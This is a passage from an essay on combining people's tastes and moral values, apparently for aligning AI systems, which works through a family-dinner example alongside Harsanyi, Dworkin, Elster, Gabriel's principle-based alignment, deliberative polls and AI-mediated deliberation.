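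When a question is unfamiliar to someone, such as what a chatbot should say about abortion, she may have no earlier value for an interviewer to distort, so researchers learn little by comparing her answer with her earlier opinion. They can still ask whether a fair-minded interviewer with other views would have led her to a different answer and, if so, whether she keeps her own once she knows that.

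### When to leave people alone

Many tastes can be learned without an interview. If Marta keeps choosing strawberry jam over marmalade, a shop can stock strawberry jam. Moral graph elicitation took fifteen minutes for a single question, and an interview that long would be a bigger nuisance to her than an occasional wrong jar. Kanwal and Tran allow that systems with little lasting influence on people can use simpler models of what those people want.

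Demanding reasons can also make people's answers worse, as it seems to have done in the poster experiment. One participant in the driverless-car study said they had settled several difficult cases by "vibes". If the interviewer had pressed for a principle, the participant might well have produced one, and the reward model would then have applied it to cases that the participant had judged better by feeling.

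An interview is easier to justify when a person's choices fit several explanations and it matters which one is right. For example, one short question would probably tell a shop whether Marta or her neighbour might want beef grown from cells. Longer questioning makes more sense when the decision is serious or affects other people, as with medical treatment. Even then, the interviewer should be able to accept "I just like it" and record it as an answer.

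## Combining the likings and values of many people

Suppose Marta, her sister and her nephew are going to share one dish, either beef stew or mushroom pie. An interviewer has recorded that Marta just likes beef and that her nephew objects to eating it. Marta and her sister each mildly prefer the stew, by 3 points on a scale all three use. The nephew objects to it on principle, by 4 points.

If Marta adds up the numbers, the stew leads by 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, so she cooks the stew. If she thinks a principle should count for more than a taste, she can multiply her nephew's 4 by a weight *w*. The stew's lead is then 6 − 4*w*, and the pie wins if *w* is more than 1.5. She could also treat his objection as a constraint, which rules out the stew whatever the others want.

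A weight and a constraint give the same dinner here, but they can come apart when more people who like stew join the table:

| Marta's rule | Two people like the stew | Four people like the stew |
|---|---|---|
| Add the numbers | +2, stew | +8, stew |
| Count the principle double | −2, pie | +4, stew |
| Treat the principle as a constraint | Pie | Pie |

If we give a principle a weight, enough small pleasures can outweigh it. Treating it as a constraint prevents this, which is reasonable if the nephew would otherwise have to eat the stew or go hungry. But two constraints can conflict. If a grandmother's religion requires lamb on this evening, no single dish can satisfy both her and the nephew.

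Extra weight also doesn't change the outcome when everyone's preference is a value. If Marta and her sister see the Sunday stew as a family tradition worth keeping, doubling all three numbers only raises the stew's lead from 2 to 4.

The argument for giving a principle extra weight is that acting against it hurts a person more than missing a treat. The nephew might be ashamed for days. But his principle is about cattle, and his shame is a poor measure of what happens to them. If killing them is wrong, it would be just as wrong if he felt less strongly, and if it isn't wrong, his conviction gives the others little reason to go without beef. Marta can reply that she is only trying to find a dinner they can share while they disagree. In that case she should first look for a third dish that they all like, as Perry's ranking by inclusiveness suggests.

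### Presenting a taste as a principle

Suppose the nephew has no moral objection to beef but dislikes its texture with a strength of 4. If Marta counts principles double, he can change the dinner by telling her that eating beef is wrong. Marta and her sister can then say that they are defending a tradition, which brings back the stew. Everyone now argues about principles, but the result is the same as if Marta had added up their tastes. The rule puts anyone who honestly says "I just like it" at a disadvantage.

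Simply adding up the scores also rewards dishonesty, because the nephew could rate his dislike a 7. But a scale with a maximum limits how far he can exaggerate. If Marta instead treats principles as constraints, he could decide the outcome just by claiming that a principle is at stake.

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, describes people who pretend to have fashionable preferences and eventually convince themselves that they have them. The Swedish participants who argued for answers they had never given also moved towards those answers. A rule that rewards people for having principles might therefore lead some to pretend to have them and then come to hold them sincerely.

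Marta could check whether her nephew still refuses beef when refusing is hard, such as when his friends are all having burgers. This would catch a casual pretence, but someone who hates the texture would refuse the burgers too. She could instead allow each guest three principled objections a year. Her guests would then save their objections for the meals they cared about most, so she would learn how strongly they felt but not whether they were defending a value or a taste.

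### Which preferences to leave out

Most philosophers and economists who have wanted to filter preferences asked whether some preferences should count at all, rather than proposing extra weight for values.

The simplest way to combine people's likings and values is to count all of them. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, describe utilitarianism as a combination of three ideas: outcomes are judged only by people's welfare or by how far they get what they prefer, the results are added up, and the right action is the one that leads to the highest total. The total doesn't depend on whose preference each number represents or why they have it. Sen and Williams complain that people then count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption.

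They also point out that a wish's importance need not be proportional to its strength. Someone could hold that a thing is important only if somebody wants it, but that how important it is depends on what the thing is. The nephew's objection might then count heavily even if he felt it only faintly. The difficulty is that if his feeling disappeared, the objection would suddenly drop from very important to worthless.

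Supporters of equal counting reply that nobody should decide whose wishes are worthy. De Vita's *Individual preferences and social justice* cites Harsanyi's "principle of preference autonomy", by which the final test of what is good for a person is what that person wants. Harsanyi imagines a young man, Peter, who could become either a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer may think that Peter has misjudged his talents or his chances of finding a job. But if Peter doesn't care whether mathematics is the nobler subject, Harsanyi sees no rational argument that Peter should have chosen it for that reason.

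However, Harsanyi corrected for preferences that rest on factual mistakes. If a patient wants the wrong medicine because he has misunderstood his illness, Harsanyi would count what the patient would want if he knew the facts. He did not require people to have reasoned about their preferences. He thought unreasoned preferences come from learning what has satisfied us before and usually serve us well, though they can also make us dislike a stranger who looks like a bad teacher we once had. Marta's unexamined liking for stew would therefore count in full, unless better information would change it.

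Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy and malice. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), he argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill between members of a moral community, so people's hostile preferences should not be counted. Owen's pleasure in an injured dog would then count for nothing, a result Perry's theory could not give. Critics can object that Harsanyi rejects Owen's preference by a moral standard that he did not get from adding up preferences. He could answer that goodwill is his reason for adding them up. That seems a fair answer about malice, but it doesn't help with the nephew, who wishes nobody harm.

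In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what people have or do themselves, from external preferences, about what others have or do. He imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, where some people who never swim favour the pool because they think theatre is immoral. Suppose 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 want neither but disapprove of plays. If everyone is counted, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin objected that the theatregoers then lose because other people think less of their way of life. Kind wishes cause a similar problem. If the 20 had voted for the pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers' wishes would have counted once through their own votes and again through their admirers' votes.

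Preferences about other people's lives can also conflict with individual rights. Sen and Williams mention a man who does not want to read a book but wants even more strongly that a woman not read it. Suppose he would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have her read it. She would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy his having to read it even more. If each decides only about their own reading, she reads it and he doesn't, though both would prefer that he read it and she didn't. Sen used a case like this to show that respecting people's rights can mean rejecting an outcome everyone prefers. The conflict disappears if only their preferences about their own reading count, because she wants to read the book and he does not.

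On Dworkin's approach, Marta has to ask what the nephew objects to. His refusal to eat beef himself counts because it is a personal preference, but his wish that his mother and aunt not eat it is external and is disregarded. If Marta can make two dishes, the sisters get their stew. In Margo's case, Dworkin gave a person's values about her own life priority over her present enjoyment. But in a shared decision he would disregard many of people's deepest values, because they are about how others should live. His approach therefore cannot support a general bonus for values.

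Dworkin can say that leaving out external preferences does no injustice to the people they concern, because those people's own preferences are counted. The nephew complains that the cattle have no vote. If Marta counted the animals' interests directly, she would not need his principle to represent them, but if she counts neither their interests nor his principle, the animals have no influence on the dinner.

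Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, defends utilitarianism as a guide for public officials but concedes that it is a poor code for private life. In "Laundering Preferences", a 1986 essay reprinted there, he argued that officials may discard some preferences before counting the rest. They could instead count everything and then forbid certain results, as a bill of rights does. Suppose a cruel joke would give three guests 2 units of pleasure each and its victim 5 units of suffering, for a total of +1. A ban on humiliating guests would stop the joke, but only after the victim had seen her distress weighed against the others' amusement, whereas discarding the cruel preferences beforehand would spare her that.

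Goodin also argues that people often launder their own preferences. They would rather not have some of their wishes, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict would rather not want his drug, and in public they offer arguments that others could accept. An official who ignores a wish that someone disowns is therefore respecting that person's preferences about their own preferences. This justifies discarding Owen's pleasure if he is ashamed of it, but if he is content with it, the official needs Harsanyi's argument or another moral one.

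### Likings that people have settled for

Marta's mother stopped asking for fish thirty years ago because nobody else in the family would eat it, and she now says she doesn't care for it. She dealt with the trouble back then by wanting less. As a result, nothing stands in the way of the likings she reports today, and she seems to have no trouble that would make her think about them.

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive. In "Sour Grapes", a chapter of Sen and Williams's collection, he compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants have shrunk to fit what people can get. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little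 opportunity and little hope may be reconciled to deprivation more easily than others. Someone who only added up reported wishes would therefore give the least to people with the lowest expectations.

Elster distinguished this resignation from learning. Someone who has lived in both the country and the city, and prefers the country, knows something that someone who could never leave her village does not. He also distinguished resignation from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. One sign of resignation is that the old wish returns when the option does. If Marta served fish every Friday and her mother began to look forward to it, her mother's earlier indifference was probably adaptive.

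This weakens the presumption that an untroubled liking is sound, but it doesn't justify overruling people who seem too easily satisfied. An official could use the same reasoning to dismiss a contented nun's wishes. It would be better to give people a real alternative and ask them again. That is easy for fish on Friday, but nobody can give a woman of seventy the education she was refused at fifteen and find out whether she would have wanted it.

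### Gabriel's case for principles

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, considers what an AI system should do when the people it serves disagree. Besides adaptive preferences, he gives two reasons it should not simply follow the preferences their choices reveal. People sometimes choose what harms them, and they have preferences, sometimes malicious ones, about other people's private conduct. Better information would not remove these problems, because a well-informed person can still want to hurt somebody.

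Gabriel proposes aligning AI with principles. A principle can leave people free to direct the system but limit what they may tell it to do. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people act as they like unless they harm others. Principles can also cover distribution, rights, and those who cannot state a preference, such as animals and people not yet born.

An assistant that orders food for a shared house could follow each resident's tastes, subject to the rule that nobody has to eat or pay for something they object to on grounds of conscience. This rule does let a value limit tastes, but the value is respect for conscience, which meat-eaters can accept too. It doesn't give the nephew's vegetarianism special authority over the other residents just because it is his value.

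Gabriel thinks designers should look for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair, rather than look for the true moral theory and build it in. Even if they found the true theory, they probably could not persuade everyone of it, and would have to impose it. He considers three ways of finding fair principles.

The first is to look for principles, such as human rights, that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. Many people agree that nobody should be tortured, but fewer agree on what goods everyone is owed. Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but wide disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them.

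Another way is to ask what people would choose behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they imagine not knowing who they will turn out to be. Gabriel thinks they might want AI to benefit the worst-off. But *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) notes that Harsanyi used a similar device and arrived at utilitarianism. At Marta's table, if the pie scores 0 for everyone, a person with an equal chance of being any of the three can expect (3 + 3 − 4)/3, or about 0.67, from the stew, so Harsanyi's chooser would take the stew. Someone who looked only at the worst position would compare −4 with 0 and take the pie. The veil stops people from favouring themselves, but it does not settle how much a principle should count.

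The remaining way is to add up people's views or let them discuss and vote on principles. Gabriel recognises that this may bring back the difficulties of combining preferences. In the survey Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, people disagreed even about whether to limit what a chatbot will do.

His proposal is still better than adding up choices. People often find it easier to agree on who decides what than on what is good, and an agreed rule gives each person something to appeal to when outnumbered. But someone still has to decide whether an objection, such as hating the texture of beef, is one of conscience.

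### Talking before counting

Discussion can give a value more influence without giving it a larger weight. If the nephew tells Marta what he has learned about slaughterhouses, and her liking for the stew falls from 3 to 0, the sum becomes 3 − 4 = −1 and the pie wins. Just calling his taste a principle gains him little, because he has to persuade Marta rather than whoever adds up the numbers.

Discussion may also make preferences easier to combine. Suppose three housemates rank beef, fish and mushroom pie. Ana's order is beef, fish, pie; Ben's is fish, pie, beef; and Cal's is pie, beef, fish. Two of the three prefer beef to fish, two prefer fish to pie, and two prefer pie to beef, so no dish beats both of the others by majority vote, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

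Now suppose Cal starts to order the dishes by how much meat they contain, from beef through fish to pie. Pie is still his favourite, so he puts fish second and beef last. Everyone's liking now falls steadily on either side of their favourite, a pattern called single-peakedness. Fish beats both other dishes, and is also the favourite of the person in the middle. When preferences have this shape and the group adopts the middle person's favourite, nobody can gain by lying about their own. Cal and Ana still disagree about dinner, but they both see the choice as being about how much meat to have.

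List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether discussion has this effect in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They used nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people receives balanced briefing papers, spends a weekend talking in moderated small groups and questioning experts, and answers the same questions before and after. The polls covered thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas and whether Australia should become a republic. For each issue, they found the single left-to-right order of the options that fitted the rankings of the most people, and measured what share of people that was.

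That share rose by about 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 13 points on the ten less familiar issues and hardly changed on the three that the public had already argued about. It rose by 15 points among people who knew the most afterwards and by 5 among the rest, which suggests that learning mattered. Agreement on the best option increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average.

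Most of these studies compare the same people before and after discussion, so something else could explain part of the change. In one poll, though, half the groups discussed a local airport first and the other half discussed sharing tax revenue first. The results suggested that most of the effect came from the on-site discussions.

Orderly rankings are easier to count, but they can leave out a principle. If most people rank power sources by weighing cost against cleanliness, the sources line up from coal through gas to wind. A resident who objects to fracking on principle might put wind first, coal second and gas last. Her ranking doesn't fit this pattern, but it isn't necessarily confused. A moderator who pressed her to think in terms of cost and cleanliness would make the rankings more orderly, but the vote would no longer reflect her objection to fracking.

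James Fishkin, who developed these polls, is more hopeful about agreement. In *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive* (2025), he argues that deliberation can reduce polarization and deepen people's judgment. Because people learned a good deal, the results on the thirteen issues support his claim about judgment more than any expectation that people will end up wanting the same thing.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to look for common ground on political questions. People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and combined the predicted rankings to pick one. Members criticised the result and the system revised it. Across experiments involving 5,734 people, participants preferred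 the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and the revised statements included dissenting views.

The participants did not talk to one another, so the system could help them find words they all accepted but could not make them face someone who disagreed. People may also endorse the same sentence because it avoids the point in dispute. The study doesn't show whether the agreement would last if a decision left some of them worse off.

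Later work has raised the question of who would take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) ran a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Those who read about discussions run with the help of AI were less willing to join, and expected lower quality, than those who read about discussions run by humans. If people who distrust AI stay away, the common ground will reflect only the views of those who took part. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues argue that AI mediation might let many more people deliberate on equal terms, but that this will take further research.

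### People who cannot defend what they value

Any method that favours preferences people can defend will tend to favour people who are good at arguing. The experiments on truisms suggest that many people hold strong values but have few arguments for them. Mr. Amato could not explain why his friend in the care home matters to him. A lawyer at Marta's table might defend a mild dislike of mushrooms by appealing to cultural heritage, while a shy guest with a lifelong religious objection to beef might say only that she would rather not eat it.

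Marta's mother has given up on fish, so she doesn't say she wants it and has had no practice in arguing for it. A plain count of what people say they want already serves people like her badly, and giving extra weight to well-defended values would therefore harm them most.

One reply is that a good discussion can help quieter people. Critics have claimed that group discussion leads to domination, meaning that a group's opinions move towards those of its more advantaged members. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, examined this claim in 21 Deliberative Polls and found no routine or strong pattern of that kind. This is reassuring about discussions with trained moderators and balanced briefings. It is weaker evidence about a family dinner, which has neither, or about a scheme that scores people's reasons, since these polls counted everyone's final answer equally.

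A better reply is to give any extra weight to the value and not to the speaker. Once one person has explained why nobody should have to eat beef against their religion, the shy guest should benefit from the argument too. Marta can also accept other evidence, such as what the guest has given up for her religion. The moral graph shares explanations in a similar way, because people can adopt a card that came from someone else's interview. These measures reduce the unfairness, but they cannot help someone whose value nobody has mentioned.

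### Comparing a taste with a principle

The sums so far assume that Marta's 3 and her nephew's 4 are on the same scale. Suppose he is reserved, and gives a 4 to a feeling that Marta would rate 7. Then the stew's total is 6 − 7 = −1, and it loses without any bonus for principles. Multiplying his 4 by just over 1.5 is enough to make the stew lose, whether the multiplier corrects for his reserve or gives extra weight to his principle. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone which of the two Marta was doing.

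Economists have long disagreed about whether anyone can compare strengths of preference between people, and in the mid-twentieth century most avoided trying. Adler explains in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* that several branches of economics now accept such comparisons and use them to evaluate policies. Harsanyi thought people make them all the time and could not make responsible moral decisions otherwise. His method is to imagine being in each person's position with that person's attitudes, setting aside your own as far as possible, and to ask which position you would prefer. He admitted that people cannot do this perfectly, but thought their answers would usually be close.

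This works fairly well for two tastes. Marta can imagine hating mushrooms as much as her neighbour does. With a principle, it is less clear what she should imagine. Her nephew might feel little distress at eating beef but refuse to do it even for a thousand pounds. Marta would give him a low number if she went by his feelings and a very high one if she went by what he would give up. She might also say she would rather be him, eating pie, because she admires people who act on their principles. That is a moral reason for preferring his position and doesn't show that he benefits more from the dinner than she does. Adler regards preferences formed for moral reasons as the wrong kind for comparing welfare.

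Rough comparisons are still possible when the difference is large. A guest with a severe nut allergy clearly has more at stake than one who likes almonds. When the difference is small, Marta can use a method that avoids comparing strengths. A vote is one such method, but it ignores how much each person cares, and the sisters would win two to one every week. If they took turns choosing, and nobody had to eat what the others chose, each person could decide how much their own principle matters to them. The nephew would get his pie every third week and could bring a sandwich on the other evenings.
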